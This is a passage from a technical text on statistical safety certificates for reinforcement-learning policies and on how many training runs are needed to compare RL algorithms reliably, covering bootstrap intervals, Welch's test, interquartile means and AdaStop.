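Schnitzer and colleagues study a single policy that has to work in many environments, such as one controlling a robot that a company will move to a new warehouse. They call each environment a task and treat tasks as independent draws from a distribution, which may be unknown. In their simplest example, a robot moves along a corridor and slips off with probability $p$ at each of five steps, so it succeeds with probability $(1-p)^5$. Each value of $p$ is a different task. The success rate is 90% when $p$ is 2% and 59% when $p$ is 10%.

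The user chooses a required performance level $B$. The safety of the policy is then the share of tasks on which its expected performance $J$ reaches that level:

$$S(B)=\Pr_{\text{task}}\left[J\ge B\right]$$

The tester has seen only $n$ tasks, and on each of those has only an estimate of $J$ from a limited number of episodes. Schnitzer and colleagues deal with the episodes first. For each sampled task, they compute a lower bound on $J$ that has a probability of at most $\beta$ of being wrong, using Clopper-Pearson for success rates and empirical Bernstein for returns. Let $k$ be the number of these bounds that fall below $B$. Their theorem states that

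$$\Pr\left[S(B)\ge 1-\varepsilon\right]\ge 1-\delta$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the solution of

$$\Pr\left[\mathrm{Bin}(n,\,\varepsilon)\le n-K\right]=\frac{\delta}{n+1}-\Pr\left[\mathrm{Bin}(n-k,\,1-\beta)<K\right]$$

$\mathrm{Bin}(m,q)$ is the number of successes in $m$ independent trials that each succeed with probability $q$. The tester relies on $K$ of the $n-k$ bounds that reached $B$. The right side is $\delta/(n+1)$ minus the chance that fewer than $K$ of the $n-k$ bounds are true, so it is the permitted error that remains for the sampling of tasks. The left side is the chance of drawing at most $n-K$ bad tasks when a fraction $\varepsilon$ of all tasks is bad. The tester may try every value of $K$ and keep the best result, because dividing $\delta$ by $n+1$ accounts for this choice.

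Suppose all 200 sampled tasks have bounds of at least $B$, with $\beta=0.0001$ and $\delta=0.01$. The right side of the equation then starts from an allowed error of about 0.005%. We can't rely on all 200 bounds, because the chance that at least one is false is 2%, or on 199, because the chance that two or more are false is about 0.02%. We can rely on 198, because the chance that three or more are false is 0.00013%, which is below the allowed error. With $K=198$, the equation gives $\varepsilon\approx7.2\%$, so we have 99% confidence that the policy will reach $B$ on at least 92.8% of new tasks.

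The second column below gives the results of the same calculation for smaller samples. The third gives the results the zero-failure formula would produce if the tester knew the performance on each sampled task exactly.

| Sampled tasks, all passing | Certified share of new tasks | With exact task performance |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 79.9% | 91.2% |
| 100 | 88.2% | 95.5% |
| 200 | 92.8% | 97.7% |

The number of episodes per task limits how high $B$ can be. At $\beta=0.0001$, a policy that succeeds in all 100 episodes has a proven lower bound of 91.2% on its success rate for that task, so no task could pass at $B=95\%$. With 1,000 successes in 1,000 episodes, the bound is 99.1%.

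The guarantee covers average performance on the new task, which suits a robot that will work in the same warehouse for years. It is weaker for a single episode. If $B$ is a 90% success rate and the policy reaches it on 92.8% of tasks, the first episode on a new task succeeds with probability at least 83.5%. A tester who cares mainly about that first episode can sample many tasks, run one episode on each, and use the ordinary formulas. Schnitzer and colleagues point out that extra episodes on the same task don't help, because they are not independent draws of a task and an episode together.

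### The experiments with PPO policies

Schnitzer and colleagues tested the theorem on policies trained with PPO in three simulated environments. Cheetah and Walker are running robots whose mass and body size vary between tasks, from about 0.37 to 2.7 times the normal values. The policy receives these two numbers along with its sensor readings. In Zones, a robot has to visit coloured areas in a given order while avoiding others, and each task is a different instruction. They set $\beta$ to 0.0001 and $\delta$ to 0.01 throughout, and used 50 tasks with 100 episodes each, 100 tasks with 300 each, or 200 tasks with 1,000 each.

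To check the results, they estimated the true safety from 10 million further episodes in each environment. The certified curves always stayed below the estimated ones. The two were closest where safety was high, which is where a certificate is most useful. The largest certificate used 200,000 episodes, a fiftieth of the number used for checking.

DKW often gave the best bounds on returns when there were few episodes per task, while empirical Bernstein tended to give the best bounds when there were more. This is because the last term of the Bernstein bound is large when there are few episodes. Returns on Cheetah and Walker lie between 0 and 1,000, and this term subtracts 233 points after 100 episodes, even if every episode had the same return. After 1,000 episodes it subtracts 23.

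The study repeated each certificate with ten evaluation seeds, which redrew the tasks and episodes but left the policy unchanged. The spread across these seeds does not measure how much the certificate would change if someone ran PPO again. Ten repetitions are also too few to confirm a 99% confidence level, since a method that was right only 90% of the time would have a 35% chance of being right all ten times. The proof justifies the confidence level, and the experiments mainly show how tight the bounds are.

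The proof requires new tasks to come from the same distribution as the sampled ones. A robot four times as heavy as normal, for example, is outside the range tested on Cheetah. Schnitzer and colleagues leave the move from simulation to real robots for future work.

### Exact performance and interval models

*High Confidence Generalization for Reinforcement Learning* by Kostas, Chandak and colleagues (2021) presents an earlier method that also bounds performance on unseen tasks. According to *Contextualize Me* (2022), a paper on policies for changing environments, an agent can use this method to decide whether to use a policy in an unfamiliar setting, given a limit on how bad performance may be. According to Schnitzer and colleagues, the method's analysis assumes that the performance on each sampled task is known exactly.

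That assumption can cause serious errors when the performance is an estimate. Suppose a policy succeeds 88% of the time on every task, the requirement is 90%, and the tester runs ten episodes per task. Nine or ten successes would look like a pass, and they occur on 66% of tasks. A tester who treated these estimates as exact would conclude that about two-thirds of new tasks meet the requirement, when none do. Running more episodes per task reduces this error, but adding more tasks does not.

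Interval models offer another way to account for limited data. In *Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments* (2024), Schnitzer, Abate and Parker build a model of each sampled task in which every transition probability has a range instead of a single value. They calculate the worst performance possible within those ranges, then extend the results to unseen tasks. This works only if the environment has a finite number of states and the tester knows which transitions are possible.

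The ranges also widen as the environment grows, because the permitted error has to cover all of them at once. The calculation then assumes the worst value in many ranges at the same time. In the corridor example, if the slip probability is 5% and its range reaches up to 6%, the guaranteed success rate after five steps is 73% instead of 77%, and the drop is larger in longer corridors. Schnitzer and colleagues compared both methods on a grid where a robot must cross one of two slippery bridges. With the same data, bounds taken directly from the episodes were always tighter, and the difference increased on a larger grid.

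None of these three methods covers retraining. A policy trained with another seed needs new episodes on the sampled tasks and a new certificate. But the tester can reuse the same tasks if nobody used them to choose or adjust the policy.

### From tasks to training runs

Schnitzer and colleagues keep the policy fixed and draw the tasks at random. Their argument also holds for one fixed task and policies from independent training runs. This extension is deduced here and is not a result from their paper.

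Let $s$ be the probability that a new run of the training code produces a policy that meets a fixed requirement, such as failing in at most 5% of episodes. If $n$ independent runs all meet it, the zero-failure formula applies with runs in place of episodes. The chance of $n$ passes in a row is $s^n$, so at confidence level $1-\delta$

$$s\ \ge\ \delta^{1/n}$$

After five successful training runs, we can be 95% confident that the next run will pass with a probability of at least 55%. This bound rises to 74% after ten successful runs and 95% after 59, but it is 5% after only one. The two certified policies in CORE-RL each come from a single run, since GS and colleagues trained each algorithm once per task.

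A team can't observe directly whether a policy meets the requirement and has to establish each pass from test episodes. Suppose a policy that doesn't meet the requirement has at most a probability $\beta$ of passing the test anyway. The chance $q$ that a new run passes the test is then at most $s+(1-s)\beta$. The observed passes put $q$ at $\delta^{1/n}$ or higher, so

$$s\ \ge\ \frac{\delta^{1/n}-\beta}{1-\beta}$$

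For ten runs, $\beta=0.05$ lowers the bound from 74% to 73%. Stricter tests, with $\beta=0.01$, bring it back to 74%, while an eleventh successful run raises it to about 76%. Modest tests are therefore enough for this purpose, as long as every run is tested.

This shorter argument also gives better results than the theorem of Schnitzer and colleagues. When all $n$ runs pass, their formula yields at most $(\delta/(n+1))^{1/n}$, which is 38% for five runs, 58% for ten and 89% for 59. The shorter argument also applies to sampled tasks. With 200 passing tasks and the settings of their experiments, it certifies 97.7% of new tasks instead of 92.8%. The higher figure is almost exactly the one for known task performance. As in the theorem, the requirement must be fixed before the test.

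The example of an algorithm-level guarantee at the start was that nine out of ten policies are acceptable. To establish this at 95% confidence, a team needs 29 successful training runs in a row. It also needs a test that good policies can pass. With a failure-rate limit of 5% and $\beta=0.01$, 90 episodes without a failure are enough, but a policy that fails 1% of the time passes this test only 40% of the time. A test of 500 episodes that allows up to 13 failures rejects bad policies just as reliably, and the same policy passes it 99.9% of the time. With this test, the whole experiment takes 29 training runs and 14,500 test episodes.

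The guarantee weakens quickly when it has to cover several future runs at once. If ten runs have passed, the chance that the next ten all pass may be as low as 5%.

Corazza, Kaminskyi and colleagues (2026) report an interval of this kind in *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning*. In their simulated gene therapy task, a program has to visit several sites in the right order to trigger a lasting recovery. They trained their method, a form of table-based Q-learning, with 50 seeds, and every seed produced a policy that triggered this recovery in most test episodes. They give a 95% interval of 92.9% to 100% for the probability that a new seed will do the same. They used an approximate formula, but the two-sided Clopper-Pearson interval has the same lower limit.

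### What the bound on the next run assumes

The next run has to use the same code, settings, training length and environment as the earlier ones. Even a small change in training length can matter. In the same gene therapy task, Corazza and colleagues trained deep Q-networks with a short memory of past observations. Over the last 20 of 501 checkpoints, 39 of the 50 runs dropped at least once from triggering the recovery in 90% or more of the test episodes to 20% or less. Whether one of those runs passes depends on when training stops, so a team has to fix the stopping rule in advance. The rule can be, for example, to keep the checkpoint with the best validation score, as long as every run follows it and the final test uses new episodes.

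The count must also include failed runs, as in the example of retraining until a proof succeeds. A team that keeps training until it has ten good policies can't claim the 74% that ten successes in a row would support. Crashed runs also count as failures, unless the cause was unrelated to training, such as a power cut. If any run fails, the Clopper-Pearson bound replaces $\delta^{1/n}$.

*Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson et al., 2023), a guide to running experiments, compares discarding bad training runs to excluding rats that do badly in maze experiments. Researchers commonly exclude such rats because geneticists have identified genes that cause poor performance on particular tasks. We have no comparable knowledge about training runs that would justify removing the bad ones.

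Runs that helped the team choose its settings don't count either. They look better than future runs will, for the same reason that the best of 20 tested policies looks better than it is. The team has to finalize the code first and then start fresh runs.

Even when all these conditions hold, the bound does not replace testing the new policy. Testing usually takes far fewer resources than training, and a certificate for the finished policy is stronger than a prediction about it. The prediction is useful before training, when a team decides whether a pipeline is reliable enough, and it becomes essential if policies are deployed without individual tests.

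### Tolerance intervals

Tolerance intervals use the policies' scores, which a yes-or-no requirement reduces to pass or fail. Such an interval contains, with a chosen confidence, at least a chosen share of the scores from all future runs. Patterson and colleagues recommend tolerance intervals for reinforcement learning because they need no assumption about the shape of the distribution and, unlike confidence intervals for the mean, don't shrink to zero width as the number of runs grows.

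The procedure sorts the scores, uses the binomial distribution to find how many can be left out, and removes that many from the two ends. With 50 runs, an exact interval that covers at least 90% of future runs with 95% confidence stretches from the worst score to the best, and no such interval exists with fewer than 46 runs. Safety depends only on the lower end, and bounding that end alone requires fewer runs. With 50 runs, at least 90% of future runs will exceed the second-lowest score, at 95% confidence.

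Using the lowest score instead gives the same formula as for the next run, but the level comes from the data rather than from a requirement the team set beforehand.

Patterson and colleagues trained 1,000 deep Q-networks on Mountain Car, in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to get up a hill, and found separate groups of runs, like those of PPO on the pendulum task. The average final return was about −425, but most runs ended near −450 and some near −250. *Understanding the effect of varying amounts of replay per step* (2023) used tolerance intervals to compare learning programs that reuse stored experience to different degrees. Going from one to eight to 32 updates per step narrowed the interval, and its lower end was higher with eight or 32 updates than with one, which a comparison of averages could have missed.

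These intervals describe measured scores. If each policy's score comes from ten episodes, the interval predicts the score on another ten-episode test, including the random variation between episodes. To make a claim about true performance, the team can replace each score with a lower confidence bound from that policy's episodes and allow for the chance that some of the bounds are false.

### PAC-Bayes certificates for trained agents

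PAC-Bayes theory gives guarantees for predictors chosen at random from a distribution. Tasdighi, Haussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Actor-Critics with Tight Risk Certificates*, apply it to an actor-critic algorithm called REDQ, which trains one network to act and several others to estimate returns. A basic version of the bound is

$$\mathrm{kl}\left(\hat L\,\middle\|\,L\right)\ \le\ \frac{\mathrm{KL}(\rho\,\|\,\rho_0)+\ln\left(2\sqrt N/\delta\right)}{N}$$

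Here $\hat L$ is the average error on $N$ data points and $L$ is the expected error on new data, both on a scale from 0 to 1 and averaged over networks drawn from a distribution $\rho$. The distribution $\rho_0$ is a starting guess chosen without looking at these data. $\mathrm{KL}$ measures how much $\rho$ differs from $\rho_0$, and $\mathrm{kl}$ is the same measure applied to two error rates.

The quality of the starting guess largely determines whether the bound is useful. With 1,000 data points, an average error of 0.05 and $\delta=0.025$, the true error is at most 0.10 if $\mathrm{KL}$ is 10. The bound rises to 0.71 if $\mathrm{KL}$ is 1,000, which can easily happen when a large network starts from an arbitrary guess. Tasdighi and colleagues therefore split the data, choose $\rho_0$ with one part and compute the bound with the rest. They extend this to up to six parts, so that each step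 bounds only the improvement over the previous one.

They train a REDQ policy, freeze it and record 100 episodes. They then fit new networks that predict the policy's discounted return from the states it visits. The certificate bounds the squared error of these predictions. It doesn't guarantee that the return is high or that the policy is safe. A policy that reliably falls over could get a very low error bound, because its poor return is easy to predict. The "risk" in the title is that the policy behaves differently from what its owner expects.

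On five simulated walking and running tasks, Tasdighi and colleagues compared the certificates with the errors measured in 100 further episodes. For well-trained policies, certificates from the recursive method had a correlation above 0.9 with the measured errors on nearly all tasks. On the humanoid robot, splitting the data into six parts gave bounds about as tight as simpler methods gave with twice the data. States from the same episode resemble each other, although the theorem requires independent data. The researchers thin out the data to reduce this problem, but thinning doesn't guarantee independence.

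Retraining with another seed requires a new certificate, because the data used for each certificate come from a single frozen policy. Tasdighi and colleagues trained five policies per task with different seeds and built separate certificates for each. They regard training a policy directly on such a bound as an open problem.

### SPoRt: a limit on every policy near a safe one

Cloete, Vertovec and Abate (2025), in *SPoRt*, derive a safety bound that holds before training begins. They start from a base policy that is already fairly safe and use test episodes to bound its probability $\varepsilon_{\text{base}}$ of breaking a safety rule. They then require that the new policy never makes any action more than $\alpha$ times as likely as the base policy does, in any state:

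$$\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(a\mid s)}\le\alpha$$

The probability of a particular sequence of states and actions is a product of the probabilities of the start, the actions and the transitions. Changing the policy affects only the action probabilities. Each of the $T$ actions in an episode can become at most $\alpha$ times as likely, so the whole sequence can become at most $\alpha^T$ times as likely. Adding up all the sequences that break the rule gives

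$$\varepsilon_{\text{new}}\ \le\ \varepsilon_{\text{base}}\,\alpha^{T}$$

PPO's clipping doesn't guarantee this bound. It compares the new policy with the previous one, so small changes can add up over many updates, and it removes the incentive for larger changes without preventing them. Cloete and colleagues developed Projected PPO, which compares every proposed policy with the fixed base policy. At each step, it replaces the proposed action distribution with the closest one that satisfies the limit and draws the action from that. The robot uses only these corrected distributions, so the bound also holds during training.

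The factor $\alpha^T$ is the main drawback. In the experiment by Cloete and colleagues, a simulated robot had to reach a goal while avoiding a hazard, and they shortened the episodes to at most 21 steps to keep the bound small. About 10,000 test episodes gave $\varepsilon_{\text{base}}=0.9\%$. With $\alpha=1.12$ the bound is about 10%, and at roughly 1.25 it reaches 100% and is useless. For episodes of 1,000 steps, which are common in simulated robotics, a 10% bound would require $\alpha$ to be about 1.0024, so no action could become even 0.3% more likely.

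The gain in performance within these limits was small. With $\alpha=1.12$, the average time to reach the goal fell from 14.0 to 13.7 steps. The theorem's bound is also very pessimistic. Even at $\alpha=100$, a bound computed from 1,000 new test episodes put the violation rate of policies trained with Projected PPO at no more than about 2.5%. But that figure is an ordinary certificate from test episodes, so anyone who relies on it no longer needs the theorem.

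Retraining with another seed does not require a new certificate, as long as the base policy, the environment, the episode length and $\alpha$ stay the same and the correction remains active. The bound applies to every policy within the limit, whatever seed, reward or number of updates produced it. For the same reason, a team may train 100 such policies and pick the fastest without correcting for the selection. The only statistical risk is that the original bound on the base policy is wrong, and Cloete and colleagues set that probability to one in ten million. The theorem does not guarantee that the new policy will perform its task well. Replacing the base policy requires a new bound from new test episodes.

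### Certificates issued during learning

Some learning algorithms produce a certificate before every episode. Steier describes these policy certificates, which Dann and colleagues introduced, as bounds on how far the current policy may be from the best possible one. The algorithm keeps an optimistic estimate of what the best policy could achieve and a pessimistic estimate of what its current policy will achieve. The certificate is the difference between the two, and it shrinks as data accumulate. A user can wait until it falls below a chosen tolerance before deploying the policy.

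The standard setting for such proofs is a tabular problem, in which the program can list every state and count how often it has tried each action there. Steier gives the number of episodes needed to get within $\varepsilon$ of the best policy as roughly

$$\frac{SAH^3}{\varepsilon^2}$$

for $S$ states, $A$ actions and episodes of $H$ steps, leaving out constants and logarithms. With 100 states, four actions, 20 steps and rewards between 0 and 1, getting within 2 points of the best return takes on the order of 800,000 episodes. A robot whose state consists of ten numbers, each rounded to ten levels, has ten billion states, and the same formula gives about 80 trillion episodes.

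Neural networks avoid this by generalizing between similar states. Theoretical guarantees can rely on this generalization only when the environment has a suitable structure, such as rewards and transitions that are linear in known features. These certificates don't apply to PPO, because it keeps no counts from which to calculate the two estimates, and its value function is a single prediction without a guaranteed margin of error.

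Where the theory applies, its guarantee covers future training runs. The confidence level refers to the randomness of the learning process, so all certificates from a new run will be true with probability at least $1-\delta$. Each run calculates its own values as it learns, without a separate test. A small value means only that the policy is close to the best one for the given reward. If the reward leaves out a hazard, even the best policy may run into it.

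## Statistical procedures for comparing training algorithms

Bounding an algorithm's failure rate at 5% takes 59 successful training runs, but researchers usually have only three to ten runs of a new algorithm and about as many of an older one. They want to know which is better on average. Most people choose the algorithm with the better average, although this does not guarantee how well the next policy will perform.

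### Intervals from a handful of runs

Suppose five training runs of one algorithm produce policies that score 620, 700, 740, 780 and 860. The mean is 740, and the standard deviation $s$ is 89. The standard error, $s/\sqrt n$, is 40. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual 95% confidence interval for the algorithm's true average:

$$\bar X\pm t_{n-1}\,\frac{s}{\sqrt n}$$

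The multiplier $t_{n-1}$ comes from Student's t-distribution. It is 2.78 for five runs, so the interval goes from 629 to 851. The formula assumes that the runs are independent and that their scores are roughly normally distributed.

Some papers use 1.96 as the multiplier regardless of the number of runs. *Minute-Scale Training for Microrobot Navigation* (2026) gives this version of the interval. The multiplier is accurate for large samples, but with five runs it narrows the interval to between 662 and 818. Even if the scores follow a bell curve exactly, intervals calculated this way contain the true average only 88% of the time with five runs and 81% with three.

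### Welch's t-test and the bootstrap

Now suppose five runs of a second algorithm score 740, 820, 860, 900 and 980, which is 120 points better on average. Welch's t-test divides the difference by its standard error:

$$t=\frac{\bar X_1-\bar X_2}{\sqrt{s_1^2/n_1+s_2^2/n_2}}$$

The test makes the same assumptions as the interval and allows the two algorithms to have different variances. In the example, $t$ is 2.12. With five runs each and equal variances, a two-sided test at the 5% level requires $|t|$ of at least 2.31, so the difference is not significant. The 95% interval for the difference runs from −10 to 250 points.

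The bootstrap uses resampling instead of a bell curve. The researcher draws five scores at random, with replacement, from the first algorithm's five, does the same for the second algorithm, and records the difference between the two averages. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95% of these differences form the interval. In the example, the interval runs from roughly 20 to 220 points. Because it excludes zero, the difference is significant under the bootstrap, though not under Welch's test.

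The bootstrap assumes that the sample resembles the distribution of runs, and five runs are too few for that. If the sample contains no failed run, resampling cannot produce one. Small samples also make bootstrap confidence intervals too narrow. With five runs whose scores are normally distributed, a 95% bootstrap interval for the mean contains the true value only about 85% of the time.

Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, show how easily a comparison based on five runs per algorithm can mislead. They compared two sets of five runs of the same code (DDPG, an actor-critic method) on the half-cheetah task, and the difference was significant under both Welch's test (p = 0.031) and the bootstrap. To find out how often this happens, they repeatedly drew two random groups from 42 runs of one algorithm and tested for a difference. With five runs per group, the bootstrap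 gave a false positive about 10% of the time and Welch's test slightly over 5%. They recommend Welch's test, preferably at a stricter level than 5%, and advise against the bootstrap with fewer than 20 runs.

### How many runs a comparison needs

A test can also miss a real difference. Its power is the probability of detecting a difference of a given size, and researchers commonly aim for 80%.

If each algorithm has $n$ runs and both have a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the standard error of the difference is $\sigma\sqrt{2/n}$. The observed difference has to exceed 1.96 standard errors to be significant at the 5% level. For that to happen 80% of the time, the true difference $\Delta$ has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.80 in all. Solving $\Delta=2.80\,\sigma\sqrt{2/n}$ for $n$ gives

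$$n\approx 15.7\,\left(\frac{\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

Detecting a difference of one standard deviation therefore takes 16 runs of each algorithm. The exact calculation with the t-distribution raises this to 17. A one-sided test, which Colas and colleagues use, requires 14.

With five runs of each algorithm, a test would detect the same difference only about 29% of the time. Significant results would also usually exaggerate the difference, because with so few runs an observed difference must be at least about 1.5 estimated standard deviations to be significant.

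Halving the difference to be detected quadruples the number of runs needed. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning on already trained models, applies the formula to a standard deviation between seeds of 5 percentage points. Detecting a gain of 5 points takes 16 seeds per version, 3 points takes 44, and 2 points takes 99. In the experiments of Tanaka and Mahmood, PPO's average spread at the end of training was 33% of the possible range, which would mean a standard deviation of about 10 points if the scores followed a bell curve. Detecting an improvement of 5 points would then take around 65 runs of each algorithm.

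The formula needs a value for $\sigma$, which usually comes from a small pilot study. Colas and colleagues calculate that detecting a difference of 0.9 standard deviations takes 17 runs. A pilot of five runs can easily underestimate the standard deviation by 40%, and the calculation then gives seven runs, with which the actual power is a little under 50%. They advise using at least 20 runs for the pilot and more runs in the main experiment than the formula gives.

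### Typical performance over many tasks

Researchers often compare algorithms on dozens of tasks, with only a few runs on each. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, developed widely used tools for this situation. They first put all scores on a common scale. For Atari games, a random policy scores 0 on this scale and an average human scores 1.

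Take an algorithm with four runs on each of three games:

| Game | Scores of the four runs | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2, 0.3, 0.3, 0.4 | 0.30 |
| B | 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 1.0 | 0.85 |
| C | 0.0, 0.1, 5.0, 6.0 | 2.78 |

The overall mean is 1.31, which suggests better-than-human performance, but it depends almost entirely on two runs of game C. The median of the three game averages is 0.85, but it would stay the same even if every run of game A scored zero.

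The interquartile mean pools all twelve scores, discards the lowest and highest quarters, and averages the rest. Here it drops 0.0, 0.1 and 0.2 at the bottom and 1.0, 5.0 and 6.0 at the top. The remaining six average 0.57.

A stratified bootstrap interval shows how much the interquartile mean might change with new runs. The researcher draws four runs with replacement from each game, recalculates the interquartile mean, and repeats this thousands of times. Drawing within each game keeps every game equally represented. The three games stay fixed throughout, so the interval doesn't indicate how the algorithm would do on a fourth game.

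A performance profile plots the fraction of runs that score above each level $\tau$. In the example, 50% of runs score above 0.5 and 17% above 1.0. If one algorithm's curve is higher everywhere, that algorithm is better by any reasonable measure, but over many tasks the curves usually cross.

Agarwal and colleagues applied these tools to Atari 100k, a benchmark of 26 games that allows two to three hours of play for training. They trained five published algorithms 100 times on each game, then drew small groups of runs at random to see what a typical paper would have reported. The published medians, each based on five to 20 runs, were often far from the value expected over repeated experiments. An algorithm called DER may be better than one called OTR, although the published medians ranked OTR higher. Getting a reasonably precise median took 50 to 100 runs, while the interquartile mean needed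 far fewer.

Another published ranking came from a difference in scoring. The results for the algorithm CURL used a protocol similar to reporting the best score reached during training, whereas the other algorithms' results used scores from the end of training. When Agarwal and colleagues scored DER by CURL's protocol, it did far better than CURL's published result.

Comparisons on other benchmarks were just as unreliable. On the full Atari benchmark, the intervals for C51 and a retuned DQN overlapped substantially, although researchers generally considered C51 clearly better. On Procgen, a set of 16 procedurally generated games, many published improvements had only a 50% to 70% probability of beating the older algorithm on a randomly chosen game.

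Two algorithms can differ significantly even when their confidence intervals overlap. If both averages have the same standard error, their 95% intervals overlap until the averages are 3.9 standard errors apart, but a difference of 2.8 standard errors is significant at the 5% level. Agarwal and colleagues therefore recommend an interval for the difference itself. They also prefer intervals to significance tests, because a yes-or-no result doesn't show how large the effect is.

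### Keeping the bad runs in view

The interquartile mean discards the worst quarter of results, and those results matter most for safety. In the example with three games, the scores 0.0, 0.1 and 0.2 could all fall to −5 without changing the interquartile mean.

It can even favour the more dangerous algorithm. The table compares the earlier pendulum example, in which 70% of runs score 800 and the rest 0, with a steadier algorithm whose runs all score 700:

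| Measure | 30% of runs fail | No run fails |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 800 | 700 |
| Interquartile mean | 720 | 700 |
| Mean | 560 | 700 |
| Average of the worst quarter | 0 | 700 |
| 10th percentile | 0 | 700 |
| Worst run | 0 | 700 |

The interquartile mean can also exclude most runs on a difficult task, because their scores fall in the bottom quarter. In *Temporal-Difference Learning Using Distributed Error Signals* (2024), a new algorithm did especially well on Hopper, the hardest of the simulated robots. The interquartile mean excluded Hopper, and the algorithm looked slightly worse by this measure than by the mean or the median.

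The interquartile mean works well for its intended purpose, which is estimating typical performance across many tasks from a handful of runs. A few extreme scores can't dominate it, and its confidence intervals are narrow. Agarwal and colleagues also recommend publishing performance profiles and the scores of all runs, which keep failures visible. But it is a mistake to use the interquartile mean alone to choose an algorithm for a task where failures do serious harm.

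Removing a single bad run by hand has a similar effect. In *Learning Multi-Timescale Interventions under Safety and Resource Constraints*, Mguni, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained their method five times on a version of the half-cheetah task. Four runs scored between 2,146 and 2,196, and the fifth collapsed to −399. With all five runs included, the method was 25 points behind the baseline, with an interval of about ±1,550, so the two were indistinguishable. Without the collapsed run, it was 487 points ahead, with an interval from 300 to 674. They keep the run in their main results and say where they leave it out. Their method is probably better most of the time, but one collapse in five runs is a serious problem for anyone who plans to deploy the next policy.

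Measures that show bad runs need more data. The worst run is simple to report, but it tends to get worse as the number of runs grows, so comparisons are fair only between algorithms with the same number of runs. If 10% of runs fail, the worst of five is a failure 41% of the time, and the worst of 20 is a failure 88% of the time. A 5th percentile calculated from ten runs is little more than the worst run. A guarantee about future runs requires a tolerance interval. Tail averages, like the conditional value at risk for episodes, account for how severe the failures are.

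When each run clearly succeeds or fails, the researcher can compare the counts with Fisher's exact test. Three failures in ten runs against none in ten gives a p-value of 0.21. At the same rates, six failures in 20 runs against none in 20 gives 0.02. Ten runs per algorithm are therefore too few to distinguish a 30% failure rate from zero with any confidence.

### Do bootstrap intervals contain the true value?

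Jordan, White and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, measured how often bootstrap intervals contain the true average. To find the true averages, they ran each of eight algorithms on each of 14 small tasks about 334,000 times. From these results they drew 1,000 artificial experiments at each of several sizes, from ten to 1,000 runs per combination. They calculated bootstrap intervals for each experiment and counted the experiment as a failure if any of the eight algorithms' intervals missed that algorithm's true average.

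The intervals were meant to fail in at most 5% of experiments. When all tasks had equal weight, Jordan and colleagues found that they failed more often than that in small experiments, and concluded that researchers shouldn't rely on them with fewer than 100 runs per algorithm and task. The threshold depends on how the tasks are weighted, and their plots put it at ten, 50 or 100 runs, so 100 is the cautious figure. (The weighting that needed only ten runs had intervals so wide that they seldom separated two algorithms.)

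Agarwal and colleagues had found good coverage with only ten runs per game, probably because their study differed from that of Jordan and colleagues in two ways. They checked one algorithm at a time, and they used the median and interquartile mean, which a few unusual runs barely affect. Jordan and colleagues required eight intervals to be correct at once and used the mean, because they wanted a measure that includes the lower tail. Anyone concerned with failures also needs such a measure, and ten runs may be too few to estimate it. If 10% of runs fail, a sample of ten contains no failures 35% of the time, and the bootstrap interval for the mean will then be too high and too narrow.

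Even reliable intervals may be too wide to distinguish similar algorithms. With 100 runs and equal weights, their average width was 0.15, on a scale where most overall scores lie between 0 and 1. Identifying the best of several similar algorithms could take 1,000 runs or more per task.

Highly cited papers have used one, three or five runs per task, but Jordan and colleagues estimate that reliable intervals would require at least 20 to 50 times as much computation. Training eight algorithms 100 times on each of 14 tasks requires 11,200 runs. At an hour per run, that takes 467 days on one machine, compared with 23 days if each algorithm is trained five times per task. Agarwal and colleagues estimated in 2021 that five runs on the full Atari benchmark required over 1,000 GPU-days, so 100 runs would have required more than 20,000.

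Jordan and colleagues conclude that benchmarks shouldn't be the only evidence for an algorithm. They want more "scientific testing", meaning controlled experiments on how an algorithm works. In one of their experiments, a program learned to move through a small grid of four rooms. They tested whether methods that encourage exploration improve the policy everywhere or only in places the program often visits, using 100 short runs per method. Starting episodes in rarely visited places improved the policy over a larger part of the grid. Unlike a ranking, this result gives designers an idea they can use elsewhere.

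They still think benchmarks are useful for checking that an idea works outside a carefully controlled setting, provided that researchers make weaker claims and report failures too. Benchmarks are also worth keeping because an engineer who knows why an algorithm explores well still doesn't know how often its training runs will fail on a particular robot. The engineer can measure that failure rate, and comparing two algorithms on one task takes far fewer runs than ranking eight algorithms on 14 tasks.

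### Stopping early

A researcher who tests after every few runs and stops at the first significant result will too often find a difference where none exists. With five equally spaced tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false positive is about 14%. As with test episodes, the remedy is to plan the tests in advance and divide the permitted false positive rate among them.

*AdaStop* (Mathieu, Della Vecchia and colleagues, 2023) uses permutation tests to compare algorithms by the scores of their training runs. If two algorithms have the same distribution of scores, it doesn't matter which scores are labelled with which algorithm. The test reassigns the labels in every possible way and checks whether the real assignment gives an unusually large difference between the algorithms. With three runs each, there are only 20 possible assignments, so the smallest two-sided p-value is 2 in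 20, or 10%, and the result can never be significant at the 5% level. With five runs each, the smallest p-value is 0.8%.

AdaStop trains each algorithm a few times, compares the results, and trains again only where the comparison is still undecided, up to a limit set in advance. Mathieu and colleagues used it to compare SAC and TD3 on the half-cheetah task. AdaStop had 82% power with an average of 12 runs per algorithm, while tests with a fixed number of runs needed 15 to reach 80%. It saves more runs when the difference is obvious, and five per algorithm were enough to show that SAC beats PPO on the same task. On Hopper, the comparison between SAC and PPO was still undecided after 30 runs each, which doesn't prove that they are equally good.

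AdaStop's exact guarantee applies to comparisons of whole score distributions, not averages. Mathieu and colleagues simulated two algorithms with the same average score. One was steady, and the other scored slightly lower than it 90% of the time and much higher 10% of the time. AdaStop wrongly reported different averages in up to 20% of trials, although the target was 5%. Training runs that split into good and bad groups can produce similar distributions, so a significant result in such cases may reflect a difference in reliability rather than average performance.

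### Pairing runs by seed

Corazza and colleagues trained every version of their method with the same 50 seeds and averaged the 50 differences between matching runs. Pairing can make a comparison more precise, because luck that affects both runs in a pair cancels out. If the scores in a pair have correlation $\rho$ and both algorithms have variance $\sigma^2$, the variance of the average difference is

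$$\frac{2\sigma^2(1-\rho)}{n}$$

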